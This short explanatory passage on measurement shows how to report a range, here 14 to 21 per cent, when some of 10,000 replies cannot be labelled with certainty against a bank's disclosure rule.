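Some replies have no single right label. The replication paper suggests counting such texts both ways and reporting a range. Suppose that 1,400 of the 10,000 replies clearly break the bank's disclosure rule, and that careful readers could defend either answer for another 700. The share that breaks the rule is then between 14 and 21 per cent. More ratings would make both ends of the range more precise, but only a clearer rule could narrow the gap between them.
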